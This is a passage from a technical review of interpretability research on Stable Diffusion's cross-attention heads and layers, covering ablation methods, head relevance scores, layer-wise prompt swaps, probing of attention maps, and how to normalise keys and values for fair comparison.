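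Park and colleagues also chose to use 30 heads based on the same 100 pictures on which they report the result, so the lead over DAAM is probably too high. Seven of the ten animals in the pictures, such as the dog and the elephant, were also among the words used to compute the animal scores. It would be fairer to choose the number of heads using five animals and report the overlap for five others. A comparison with random sets of 30 heads would also be useful, because part of the difference between 30 and 128 heads could come from using fewer heads, regardless of which ones.

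The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger, at 0.16 for the middle threshold, and doesn't depend on fine tuning. Scores computed from thousands of unrelated pictures therefore predict which heads place an animal's name on the animal. This result concerns placement, so it complements ordered weakening, which tests what the heads write.

### Finding heads for a horn or a single word

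Park and colleagues' 34 concepts are broad, and some heads may have narrower roles. *Patch Explorer* (Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that displays the output of each cross-attention head as a grid over the picture. Users can select part of a grid and multiply the output there by any number, or replace it with the output for a different prompt.

Two heads found with this tool, numbers 3 and 4 in layer 9, seem to produce a unicorn's horn. Setting their output to zero removed the horn, and amplifying it made the horn more prominent. The same changes worked on other horned animals. Applying the word "unicorn" to selected positions in the relevant heads gave a horn to a Pegasus. Turning down another head, number 7 in layer 8, removed the Pegasus's wings, leaving an ordinary horse.

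These edits are more specific than any in the HRV experiments, since they change one part of an animal and leave the rest recognisable. But Grabe and colleagues found the heads by exploring individual pictures, so the result may be partly due to chance. The best evidence against chance is that removing the same heads also affects other horned animals. A full test would count how often the horn disappears across many seeds when these two heads are removed, and how often it disappears when two other heads from the same layer are removed instead.

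Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, removed one word at a time from a prompt and regenerated the picture with the same random seed. For each head, they calculated a "spike score", which measures how much the distribution of the tokens' contributions changed. They report that heads in Stable Diffusion specialise, and that the patterns vary across denoising steps.

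A high spike score identifies a head that responds to the missing word, but it can't show that this head caused the change in the picture. Removing "red" from "a red car" changes the embedding of "car", moves it one position earlier and adds a padding token, so many heads may respond for reasons unrelated to redness. Replacing "red" with another one-token colour avoids the change in position. The spike score could then help shortlist heads, and changing those heads directly would show which ones affect the picture.

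### Zeroing, averaging or reversing a head

Grabe and colleagues set a head's output to zero, while Park and colleagues reversed part of it. A third option, mean ablation, replaces the output with its average over other prompts. These changes can have very different effects. For example, a head might add 5 units of red at some position, 2 from the prompt's words and 3 from the start marker, end marker and padding. Over many other prompts, it might add 4 units on average.

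| Intervention | Units of red afterwards | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | |
| Set the output to zero | 0 | Whether the picture depends on anything the head writes |
| Replace it with the average | 4 | Whether the picture depends on what the head writes for this prompt in particular |
| Multiply the words' attention maps by −2 | −1 | Whether the head can remove the concept by subtracting the words' values |

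Zeroing a head also removes the 4 units that it adds to most pictures. Training adapted later layers to that constant contribution, so removing it may change the picture even if the head carries nothing specific to "red". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of such experiments on language models, similarly notes that replacing a head's output with its average is less likely than zeroing it to produce activations that never occur in normal use.

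Replacing a head's output with the average, called mean ablation, is more specific, but its effects can be too small to notice. In the example, it removes only 1 of the 5 units, so the head may still contribute to the redness even if the picture stays red. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared the two approaches in language models and found that mean ablation often did not clearly distinguish between groups of heads.

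Negative scaling has the largest effect, which makes it good for ranking heads. But it doesn't show that the model needs a head to draw the concept, because a negatively scaled head that subtracts red can cancel the red that other heads have added. Park and colleagues tried different factors on two prompts, "an orange rose" and "photo of grapes", and report that weakening a concept worked well with factors below 0. If a factor of 0 doesn't remove the concept, other heads are probably supplying it too.

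Such redundancy also limits experiments that remove one head at a time. Kadem and Zheng note that when two components do the same job, removing only one has little effect, though removing both may have a large effect. Ordered weakening partly avoids this problem because earlier heads stay weakened while more are weakened.

Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, used another method that they also call ablation. They multiplied a head's logits by 0.00001, which makes them nearly equal, so the head gives every token about the same weight at every image position. The head no longer places words in particular areas, but it still writes the average of all the values, which can contain a colour from the prompt, such as red. The method therefore tests whether the head's placement of words matters.

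Jeong and Lee studied prompts in which one concept crowds out another, such as "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", which usually produces a castle and no coaster. They counted a prompt as fixed if ablating any single head restored the balance without ruining the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this worked for 45.3% of 300 such prompts, compared with 77.6% of 500 prompts that reproduce training images. In version 2.1, it worked for only 12.0% of the crowding-out prompts. Ablating two or three heads at once in version 1.4 ruined more pictures but improved few additional prompts.

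They conclude that dominance depends on many heads, while memorisation depends on a few. The comparison is informative, but the percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Each prompt in version 1.4 had 128 opportunities to be fixed. If each head had an independent 0.5% probability of fixing the picture by chance, 47% of prompts would count as fixed.

The evidence on memorisation is less consistent than this contrast suggests. As a control, Lian and colleagues turned down three randomly chosen heads per layer, which reduced copying moderately, but less than turning down the three most affected heads. This fits their claim that a few heads matter most, since a random three out of eight will often include one of them. But *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) found that for pictures copied almost exactly, weakening selected heads reduced similarity to the training image only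 to about 0.3, while weakening all the heads in the same blocks reduced it to about 0.1. That study selected heads by how sharply they attended to a trigger word, so a different selection might have done better.

Lian and colleagues also consider it too coarse to turn down an entire head. Their final method compares the head's output for the real prompt, h, with its output for the empty prompt, u. It takes the difference r = h − u and removes the part of h that lies along r:

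h* = h − λ (h·r / ‖r‖²) r

If λ = 1, h = (3, 1) and u = (1, 1), then the difference is (2, 0) and the new output is (0, 1). The second coordinate, which doesn't depend on the prompt, stays at 1. The first coordinate falls from 3 to 0, below its empty-prompt value of 1, so the formula removes 3 when the prompt added only 2.

For colour, the crossed prompts allow a more specific test. In one head, an investigator could replace the values of "car", the colour word, the end marker and each padding token with their respective averages over all ten colours. The head's output would then be the same whatever colour the prompt named, while its contribution to the car's shape would stay close to normal. If a car that was red is no longer red after the replacement, its colour in the image depends on the colour information from that head.

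### What a head relevance vector can miss

Every update counts toward one of the listed concepts, even if the head responds to none of them. A head with no preference would give each of the 34 concepts about 3% of its counts. A head that gives colour an average weight of 0.031 and everything else slightly less, for every picture, would give colour all of its counts. A high score therefore indicates a consistent preference, which may be very weak.

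The preference may also be unrelated to what is in the picture. If the keys of animal words point in the same direction as the head's average query, animals will come first whether the picture shows a truck or a dog. The 1,000 ImageNet prompts make this easy to check, because their class names identify what each picture should show. If a head really detects animals, its count for animals should be much higher for the animal classes than for the vehicle classes.

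The scores can also depend on which concepts are listed. The 34 concepts don't include horns, so a head for horns would probably add to the count for animals or for something unrelated. Park and colleagues tested how sensitive the scores are to the list by adding tableware as a 35th concept, and found that the other vectors hardly changed. Adding a close competitor of an existing concept, such as paints alongside colours, would be a harder test.

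The procedure encodes each word alone, which is a more serious limitation for anyone studying how a model colours objects. The key of "red" then contains no information about a car, and the procedure never uses the key of "car" from "a red car", which can contain the colour. A head could therefore have the highest colour score of all 128 and still treat red cars and blue cars alike.

A modified test could address this by comparing the head's queries, while the model generates a red car, with ten versions of the key for "car", taken from prompts such as "a red car" and "a blue car", and counting how often the red version ranks first. Unlike the original procedure, this test has a correct answer, and a head that ignored colour would be right about 10% of the time. Averaging only over the positions on the car would keep the background from determining the result.

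One head may serve several concepts. The scoring counts only the top concept, so a head in which colour always comes a close second to animals gets a colour score of zero, even though it may contribute a lot of colour. Weakening a head also affects its whole output. Park and colleagues warn that weakening the heads least relevant to one concept may damage others, which makes the pictures from that order hard to interpret. To find out how separate the concepts are, an investigator could weaken heads in order of their colour scores and measure both the colour and the object, then repeat the test using the scores for the object's category. If the same heads carry both, colour and object will fade together in either order.

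## How the roles of cross-attention layers differ

All the heads in a layer receive the same image features and their outputs are added together, so whole layers may have roles too. Researchers can test a layer by giving it a different prompt from the rest of the network, which in Stable Diffusion 1.x only requires computing that layer's keys and values from other text embeddings. If 15 layers receive "a red car", one receives "a blue car" and the car turns blue, that layer is enough to set the colour. In the reverse test, if 15 layers receive "a blue car", one keeps "a red car" and the car stays red, the other layers can't change the colour without it.

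This is a form of activation patching, which *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes as running a model on two prompts and swapping internal activations to see which are sufficient to change the output. *Structure-retained low-rank adapters for weather synthesis* (2026) applies a similar pair of tests to Stable Diffusion XL, but with image outlines instead of words. It removes the outline information from one block at a time, or from every block except one.

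Both tests can miss a role that layers share. Suppose the car turns blue whenever at least three layers receive "blue". Giving "blue" to only one layer then changes nothing, and neither does giving "red" to one layer while the other 15 receive "blue", so every layer looks irrelevant. Researchers therefore often swap the prompt in groups of layers. A swap also changes keys and values together, so it can't show whether a layer affects colour through the keys, which help determine where the word acts, or through the values, which carry its content.

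### Different prompts for different layers

In *P+* (2023), Voynov, Chu and colleagues gave different prompts to different layers. They found that the coarse layers, which work on the smallest grids, determine the object, while the shallow layers, closer to the network's input and output, determine its appearance, including its colour. They also introduced a way to learn a separate token for each layer from a reference image.

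Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth Multiple Words*, refined this division by varying the prompt across both layers and denoising steps. They numbered Stable Diffusion's 16 cross-attention layers in the order the network runs them and reached the following conclusions.

| Attribute | Layers that determine it | Image grids | Part of the denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and style | 3–5 and 10–13 | 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 | First 40% |
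| Object | 6–9 | 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 | From 20% to 80% |
| Layout | 6–9 | 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 | First 20% |
| None of these | 1–2 and 14–16 | 64 × 64 | |

In the main example, the outermost layers received a prompt for a blue, sitting lizard in graffiti style throughout. Layers 3–5 and 10–13 started with a prompt for a red lizard in oil-painting style. Layers 6–9 started with a prompt for a green, standing cow, then switched to one for a green, sitting cat. The result was a red, standing cat in oil-painting style. The colour and style came from the prompt for layers 3–5 and 10–13, the pose from the first prompt for layers 6–9, and the animal from the second.

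The two studies agree that the innermost layers determine the object. *P+* includes the 64-by-64 layers among those that carry colour, while Agarwal and colleagues consider them irrelevant. But the lizard example only shows that "red" in seven layers overrides "blue" in five. The outer layers might still add colour if the prompt for the other layers named no colour. Giving "blue" to the outer layers and "a cat" to the rest would test this.

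In a 2025 supplement, Agarwal and colleagues used CLIP similarity to measure how objects changed as they replaced one prompt with another in more and more layers, beginning with the innermost. Similarity to the original object fell most over the first few layers. This fits their account, but they also replaced those layers first. If replacing any four layers were enough to change the object, similarity would fall in much the same way. Repeating the test starting from the outermost layers would distinguish the two explanations.

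They also built MATTE, an editing method that learns separate tokens for colour, style, object and layout from a reference image and uses each token only in its own layers and steps. In a survey of 24 people, MATTE's images received 74.6% of the votes, compared with 12.2% for *P+* and 13.2% for a method that divides the prompt only by step. This supports dividing the prompt by both layer and step, although MATTE also trains its colour and style tokens to differ from each other, which may explain some of its lead.

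A single layer can sometimes control style. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) gave one layer the prompt "a painting" while the others kept prompts such as "A town in the style of Monet", and found that only layer 8 could control the style. If layers are numbered in the order they run, layer 8 is in the innermost group, where Agarwal and colleagues found no effect on style in their version of the model. However, some software lists the middle block last and counts from zero, which would make "layer 8" the tenth layer to run and put it in their colour and style group. Naming the block as well as the number avoids this confusion.

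### Probing each layer's attention maps

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, trained a small neural network to identify a word from its attention map. They collected five sets of 2,000 examples, each with one map per layer, averaged over the denoising steps:

- the animal word in "a/an {animal} standing in the park", with ten animals and 200 random seeds
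- the colour word in "a {colour} car", with ten colours and 200 seeds
- the colour word in "a {colour} {object}", with ten colours, 100 objects and two seeds
- the word "a" in the car prompts
- the word "car" in the same prompts

They also trained a probe on the car prompts and tested it on other objects. The table shows the results averaged over the ten animals or colours. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

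| Layer | Animals | Colours of cars | Colours of 100 objects | Trained on cars, tested on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 68% | 98% | 35% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 98% | 63% |
| 4 | 96% | 92% | 96% | 55% |
| 5 | 95% | 99% | 100% | 69% |
| 6 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 45% |
| 7 | 98% | 90% | 66% | 36% |
| 8 | 97% | 95% | 76% | 25% |
| 9 | 98% | 94% | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 97% | 94% | 88% | 34% |
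| 11 | 75% | 88% | 62% | 49% |
| 12 | 90% | 84% | 94% | 59% |
| 13 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 79% |
| 14 | 88% | 47% | 77% | 32% |
| 15 | 89% | 74% | 86% | 43% |
| 16 | 94% | 71% | 91% | 54% |

The two middle columns follow the caption in Liu and colleagues' supplement, whose text gives them in the opposite order.

The probe easily identified animals in nearly every layer, and colours too when the training and test prompts had the same form. The last column is more informative because the probe had to identify colours on unfamiliar objects. Its accuracy fell to 49% on average and became erratic. In layer 11, it identified every pink example but no purple or black ones, so it may have been biased towards certain answers.

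The grid each layer number refers to is uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe layers 3, 6, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 16 as the last in their blocks, but in running order the last layers are 2, 4, 6, 7, 10, 13 and 16. Their list would fit if the numbering began with the three up blocks, followed by the middle block and the down blocks. The 32-by-32 layers did best in the last column under both numberings, averaging 61% in running order and 56% with the up blocks first. This partly supports the claim that layers of intermediate size matter most for colour, but the probes did not measure whether any layer changes the picture's colour.

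### Why a map is not a key

These scores give little information about the keys themselves. A colour word's key doesn't depend on the seed or on the object after it, so each set of colour maps comes from only ten different keys per head. A probe could easily tell those keys apart. Maps for the same colour vary because the image varies.

Each weight in a map also depends on the image's query at that position and on the keys of all the other tokens. A probe could therefore recognise "giraffe" from the giraffe's outline in the map, even if the key carried no information about long necks. It could also recognise a colour from the total attention its word receives. If "white" received twice as much attention as "red" everywhere, their maps would have the same shape but be easy to tell apart. Rescaling every map to the same total before training the probe would remove that clue.

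Keys can also differ in ways that a map doesn't show. Each key has 40 to 160 coordinates, but at any one position the map reduces it to a single weight. If the difference between the keys for "red" and "blue" is perpendicular to every query, it doesn't appear in the map. The values don't affect the map of their own layer, so a layer with low accuracy could still write most of the colour.

The maps for "a" and "car" help show where the colour information comes from. The key of "a" can't contain the colour, and the colour could be identified from its maps only 12% of the time. For "car", whose key can contain the colour, the figure was 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the maps of "car" contain colour information, but much of that average comes from orange, at 80%. Fathi and colleagues' finding that "a purple carrot" shifted the attention for "carrot" to an eggplant is a clearer sign that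 an object word's map can depend on colour. It also shows that the map depends on what else is in the image.

Liu and colleagues also tested reusing the original picture's attention maps in the edited picture. When they reused the maps from a picture of a dog in every layer, the dog did not fully turn into a rabbit, but the edit succeeded when they did not replace the maps. They take this as evidence that the maps contain features of the dog, though the maps may simply have placed the rabbit in a dog-shaped area.

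### Shape, contour and texture in the decoder

Yin and colleagues, whose *ColorEdit* changes colours through the values, also interpreted the layers from attention maps. For prompts such as "a photo of" an object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they averaged the object's maps within each block. The maps were blurred in the down blocks but showed the object's shape, contour and texture progressively more clearly across the three up blocks. Yin and colleagues conclude that the three up blocks determine these properties in turn.

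The maps' sizes could explain much of this sequence. The up blocks work on grids of 16 by 16, 32 by 32 and 64 by 64, and a 16-by-16 map enlarged to 512 pixels is too coarse to show fur, whatever the layer does. A fair comparison would shrink all the maps to 16 by 16 first.

The third up block contains layers 14 to 16, which Agarwal and colleagues found to have no effect on colour, style, object or layout. This is compatible with the observation that a word's map traces texture in this block. The queries may already contain texture from earlier layers, which the map can trace without having caused it. One could test this by giving the third up block an empty prompt and checking whether the texture survives.

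*Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (Agarwal, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of grid size by comparing five layers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that all work at 16 by 16, two on the way down and three on the way up. In a picture of a tennis court, the map for "racquets" covered the racquets in the last two up layers but the net in the other three layers. The map for "people" covered the player in the first up layer and the seated spectators in the second down layer. Neither set of maps was consistently better. This is only one picture, but it shows that layers with the same grid size can map a word to different parts of an image.

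They also measured how useful a layer's queries are to a language model that answers questions about images. On one test, queries from a 16-by-16 down layer scored 33.4, and queries from an up layer of the same size and width scored 45.3. So the image features compared with the keys also change with depth, and identical keys in two layers could produce different attention maps.

### Grid size, head width and individual heads

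In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a difference between the 64-by-64 and 16-by-16 layers may come from grid size, from depth in the network, or from head width, which is four times as large in the 16-by-16 layers. In version 2.1, the number of heads changes instead of their width. Correcting for width and scale helps when comparing key and value vectors, but it can't separate the effect of grid size from that of depth.

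The supplement by Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues shows the cross-attention maps for "a ball" in layers 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, all at 16 by 16. The layout appeared mainly in layers 6, 8 and 9. Grid size and head width can't explain this difference between layers.

A layer's effect may also come from one or two of its heads, such as the pair in layer 9 that seems to produce a unicorn's horn. In a diffusion transformer, Wang and colleagues found that head 3 in layer 4 consistently linked a shape word to its object, wherever the word appeared in the prompt. Calling layer 4 a "shape layer" would hide that head's role. Prompt swaps can test whether a single head is responsible if one computes the new keys and values for that head and leaves the layer's other heads unchanged. If this is enough to turn the car blue, the role can be assigned to that head rather than to the whole layer.

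### Layer tests on Stable Diffusion XL

Stable Diffusion XL stacks up to ten cross-attention layers at the same grid size and width, so the effect of depth is easier to study by itself. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) used prompt swaps to find the layers responsible for written text in an image, such as the words on a sign. The table shows the results as more of the 70 layers received the new prompt. Prompt similarity is measured with CLIP, and a structural similarity of 1 means the picture did not change.

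| Layers with the new prompt | Similarity to new prompt | Similarity to old prompt | Match with new written text | Structural similarity to old picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 55–56 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 55–57 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 54–63 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| All 70 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

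Changing three layers gave 87% of the improvement in written text that changing all 70 did, and altered the rest of the picture much less. Layer 55 had little effect alone, and most of the improvement came when layer 56 was added. Testing layer 56 alone would show whether it needs layer 55. If the layers are numbered in the order they run, all three belong to one stack of ten with the same grid and the same number and width of heads, so these properties can't explain why the three matter so much more than their neighbours. However, written text is a specialised task, and colour may be spread across more layers.

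Hu (2026), in *Abstract-LoRA*, swapped prompts in larger blocks of the same model. Changing "woman" to "man" in block B2 changed the person but not the background, while changing "plain background" to "complex background" in block B1 changed the background but not the person. Hu judged this by eye and with CLIP similarity, but reported no scores for the swaps. For a third block, B3, Hu relied on earlier work linking it to style.

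Some further evidence suggests that B3 affects colour. Hu trained small additions to the model's weights on an image containing only rectangles in a painting's main colours, then added them to B3 at half strength. Similarity to the painting's style rose in all four groups of test images, from 0.87 to 0.91 in the first, and three of the groups lost little content. Hu did not try the same additions in B1 or B2, so the colours might transfer there too. In *Conditional Balance*, Cohen, Nir and Shamir (2025) restricted style and structure inputs to the layers most sensitive to each, which reduced artifacts when they combined several inputs.

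Swapping the prompt in the cross-attention layers replaces less of the text information in XL than in earlier versions, because XL also adds text information to the signal that encodes the denoising step. *Identity Decoupling for Multi-Subject Personalization of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) attributes XL's less consistent cross-attention maps to this second route. If "red" is swapped for "blue" only in the cross-attention layers, the second route still carries "red", and the layers may seem to influence colour less than they do. Repeating the test with a neutral prompt in the second route would show how much that route affects the result.

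## Normalising comparisons across heads and layers

Attention logits have no common scale across heads, so heads can't be compared directly by their scores. Park and colleagues measured the differences in scale in Stable Diffusion 1.4 while computing their head relevance vectors. For each head, they took the absolute values of the logits between image queries and concept words and averaged them over words, image positions, 50 denoising steps and 2,100 prompts. These averages ranged from 0.51 for head 1 in layer 16 to 4.11 for head 4 in layer 15, a factor of 8.1. The table gives the range within each layer, with head numbers in brackets.

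| Layer | Smallest mean size | Largest mean size | Average of eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 (8) | 1.89 (7) | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.89 (7) | 1.43 (4) | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.33 (3) | 2.42 (2) | 1.79 |
| 4 | 1.10 (3) | 2.18 (6) | 1.55 |
| 5 | 1.30 (8) | 1.72 (7) | 1.47 |
| 6 | 1.41 (3) | 2.30 (5) | 1.78 |
| 7 | 1.30 (3) | 3.04 (7) | 1.97 |
| 8 | 1.24 (1) | 2.14 (8) | 1.67 |
| 9 | 1.32 (6) | 2.19 (2) | 1.83 |
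| 10 | 1.14 (2) | 2.17 (4) | 1.70 |
| 11 | 1.64 (2) | 2.38 (3) | 2.18 |
| 12 | 1.26 (1, 7) | 2.36 (2) | 1.65 |
| 13 | 1.27 (8) | 1.66 (5) | 1.48 |
| 14 | 0.98 (5) | 2.35 (8) | 1.49 |
| 15 | 0.76 (6) | 4.11 (4) | 1.88 |
| 16 | 0.51 (1) | 1.84 (4) | 1.20 |

The two extremes are unusual, since 119 of the 128 heads lie between 1 and 2.5. The layer averages differ by a factor of only 1.9, so dividing each score by its layer's average would leave most of the variation in place. In layer 15, for example, the largest value is more than five times the smallest. Head width and image grid can't explain variation within a layer, because all eight heads share them.

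### What counting winners discards

Softmax turns these differences in scale into differences in weight. If one head's logits are 4 for colour, 2 for animals and 0 for vehicles, colour gets a weight of 0.87. If another head's logits are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the ranking is the same, but colour gets only 0.42. Adding up the weights over many pictures would give the first head about twice the colour score of the second, even if colour came first every time in both.

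Park and colleagues avoid this by counting only how often each concept comes first, which discards the margins and the lower-ranked concepts. The count also hides a real difference between the two heads, because the one with small logits distinguishes much less between words.

Averaging each concept's rank would keep information about the runners-up. Converting the logits at each position to z-scores, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, would keep the relative margins. However, both sets of logits above become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the z-scores don't show which head has the stronger preference.

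Counting winners doesn't completely remove the effect of scale, because the procedure applies softmax before it averages over the picture. Suppose a picture has four positions. At one of them, the logits are 4 for animals and 0 for colour, and at the other three they are 0 for animals and 1 for colour. Colour wins with an average weight of 0.55. Dividing all the logits by 8 makes animals the winner, with 0.51. The concept that leads at most positions tends to win when logits are large, but the one with the highest mean logit usually wins when they are small.

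The mean size of the logits is also an imperfect measure of scale. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits at a position, which is one of several exact symmetries of attention that *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) derives. Logits of 104, 102 and 100 give the same weights as 4, 2 and 0, although their mean size is 102 instead of 2. The value of 4.11 may therefore partly reflect a shared offset. The value of 0.51 is more informative, because logits of that mean size differ from their own average by at most 1.02 on average. The standard deviation of the logits across words at each position, averaged over the picture, would be a better measure.

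Rescaling the finished scores can also cause problems. Park and colleagues make the entries for each concept average 1, so the largest possible entry is 128 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 1,300 in Stable Diffusion XL. When they used the XL scores to stop "A rose-colored vase" from producing actual roses, the rose colour spread over most of the image. They suspect that some entries had become too large and suggest capping them.

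### Keys have no fixed coordinates

The size of a logit difference is a real property of a head, but the length of a key is partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace Q by QA and K by K(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The product of queries and keys is then

(QA)(K(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QAA⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

so every logit stays the same, and so does every image. The keys, however, may now have different lengths and lie at different distances from one another.

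In the earlier four-point example, the keys for red and blue cars and cups were (±3, ±1), and colour explained 90% of their variance. Stretching the second axis of the keys by 4 raises the variance along that axis from 1 to 16 and leaves the variance along the first at 9. If we also divide the second coordinate of every query by 4, the model's output stays the same.

| | Original coordinates | Second key axis stretched by 4 |
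|---|---|---|
| Key for "red car" | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Key for "blue car" | (−3, 1) | (−3, 4) |
| Example query | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) |
| Dot product of the query with "red car" | 5 | 5 |
| Colour's share of the variance | 90% | 36% |
| Cosine similarity of the two keys | −0.80 | 0.28 |

The top principal component of the original keys separates red from blue, but in the stretched version it separates cars from cups. Silhouette scores, t-SNE and UMAP depend on distances between keys, so they can change as well. Rotating the keys or multiplying them all by one constant changes none of these results, although the multiplication changes the keys' lengths. A linear probe can undo any invertible change by adjusting its weights, so its best possible accuracy stays the same. But many standard implementations penalise large weights, so the accuracy they reach may depend on the coordinates.

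*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) showed how much this freedom can affect a ranking of heads. Kim ranked heads by gradient size, which measures how strongly a model's error responds to small changes in a head's weights, then multiplied each head's query weights by a constant and divided its key weights by the same constant. The text classifiers' predictions did not change, but in 66 tests, the top three heads before and after rescaling typically had only one in common. In the most extreme case, Kim used the rankings from two equivalent versions of a classifier to choose 22 heads to remove. The two sets differed in four heads, and the resulting models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%.

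Kim chose those scalings deliberately, and ordinary training seems to produce much milder ones. In eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 gave the paired matrices equal norms. If Stable Diffusion is similar, comparisons of raw key lengths may be only slightly off. However, these factors describe only the overall scale of a pair of matrices, so they don't rule out the unequal stretching that changed the four-point example.

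A head's attention depends on its keys only through the logits, so a pattern in the keys that disappears under a change of coordinates can't explain how the head places words. The coordinates that training produces may still be meaningful. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out that networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components, and they conclude that a similarity measure should not ignore the relative scale of different directions. This is a good reason to think that raw keys are not stretched at random.

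Kim's test is easy to adapt to keys. An investigator can multiply a head's keys by a random invertible matrix, make the compensating change to the queries, check that the logits have not changed, and repeat the analysis. If the head no longer seems to group prompts by colour, the original grouping depended on the coordinates.

### Measuring keys through the queries

The simplest way to remove the arbitrary coordinates is to multiply each key by W_Qᵀ. For a token with embedding c, this gives cW_KW_Qᵀ, a vector with as many entries as the image features have channels. Its dot product with the features at a position, divided by √d, is the logit. The vector depends on the head only through the combined query-key matrix, so a change of basis inside the head doesn't affect it. Computing it doesn't require generating images. However, it weights every direction of the image features equally, including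 directions in which the features hardly vary.

Using real queries solves that problem. If two keys differ by δ, the average squared difference between their logits is

δMδᵀ / d,  where M = QᵀQ / N

Here Q contains N queries from many images, positions and steps. Running PCA on the keys after multiplying them by the square root of M therefore finds the directions that affect the logits most.

In the four-point example, suppose the queries' two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. Colour then explains 90% of the variance in the weighted keys. Stretching the second key axis by a factor of 4 reduces the mean square of the second query coordinate to 1/16, so the weighted variances are still 9 and 1. If that mean square were 9 before the stretch, colour and object would each explain 50% in any coordinates. If the first query coordinate were always zero, colour would not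 affect this head's attention, however far apart the red and blue keys were.

Whether to centre the queries before computing M depends on what is being studied. If the queries are centred, M is their covariance and counts only changes that affect some positions more than others, which is more useful for studying where a word acts. Otherwise, M also counts changes that raise a word's logit across the whole picture. Queries change during denoising, so M may differ between early and late steps.

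Researchers who compress the stored keys of language models have the same problem, because they want to drop dimensions without changing attention. *KQ-SVD* (Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau, 2025) compared three methods in Llama and Mistral models. Decomposing the keys alone approximated the keys best, but decomposing the product of keys and queries approximated the attention scores better. The results of the third method, which stacked keys and queries and decomposed them together, depended on their relative scale. Multiplying the keys by 10 and dividing the queries by 10 made this method little better than decomposing the keys alone.

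*SAKI-RoPE* (2026) likewise argues that PCA on keys minimises the wrong error because it leaves out the queries, and *AttSVD* (2026) weights keys by QᵀQ for the same reason. *Token2Tile* (2026) applies the idea to video diffusion transformers, reducing queries and keys from 128 dimensions to 32 while minimising the error in their dot products. These methods are designed for speed rather than interpretation, but a PCA plot of keys needs the same weighting.

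A more targeted approach is to look for the part of the query-key interaction that depends on one property. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare each query with one key that matches it in that property and one that doesn't. They average the products qᵀk separately for matching and non-matching pairs, subtract one average from the other and decompose the difference. In a small attention model with two known properties, swapping the matching parts of two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size had a much smaller effect.

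Lee and colleagues also applied the method to language models, and it would suit the study of colour in Stable Diffusion. One could take queries from positions on a red car and compare the key of "car" from "a red car" with the key of "car" from "a blue car". The individual components would still depend on the head's coordinates, because changing the basis turns the matrix of differences C into AᵀC(A⁻¹)ᵀ, but the sum of its diagonal entries stays the same. Divided by √d, this sum is the average logit advantage of the matching colour, so it can safely be compared between heads.

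### Measuring values through the output matrix

Values have the same problem. Replacing V by VB and W_O by B⁻¹W_O leaves the head's output unchanged, because

(VB)(B⁻¹W_O) = VW_O

If the four points were values instead of keys, stretching the second axis by 4 would again reduce colour's share to 36%, and dividing the second row of the head's output matrix by 4 would keep every image the same. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product W_VW_O can be identified from attention's output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), which looks for equivalences between separately trained models, similarly describes each head by its QK and OV products.

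Values are simpler to normalise than keys. Multiplying each value by W_O gives the vector that the token would add to the image features if it received all the attention. This calculation requires no images. PCA, distances and variance shares computed from these vectors do not depend on the head's internal coordinates.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures how much each token contributes by multiplying its attention weight by the length of vW_O, an approach called norm-based analysis. In BERT, a language model, the separator token received a lot of attention but contributed little, because its vW_O was short. The rank correlation between attention weight and the length of vW_O was −0.69 across separator tokens, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

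Common words also tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. In a German-to-English translation system, using the lengths as well as the weights matched source and target words more accurately than using the weights alone. The translation result is the closest to text-to-image models because it also involves cross-attention.

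The start marker in Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be an obvious place to try multiplying attention weights by vector lengths, because it receives most of the attention but may contribute little to the picture. For example, if the start marker had a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.5, it would contribute 0.45. If "red" had a weight of only 0.05 but a vector of length 12, it would contribute more, 0.6. The start marker's real vector lengths are easy to get, because its embedding is the same in every prompt and each head needs only one calculation.

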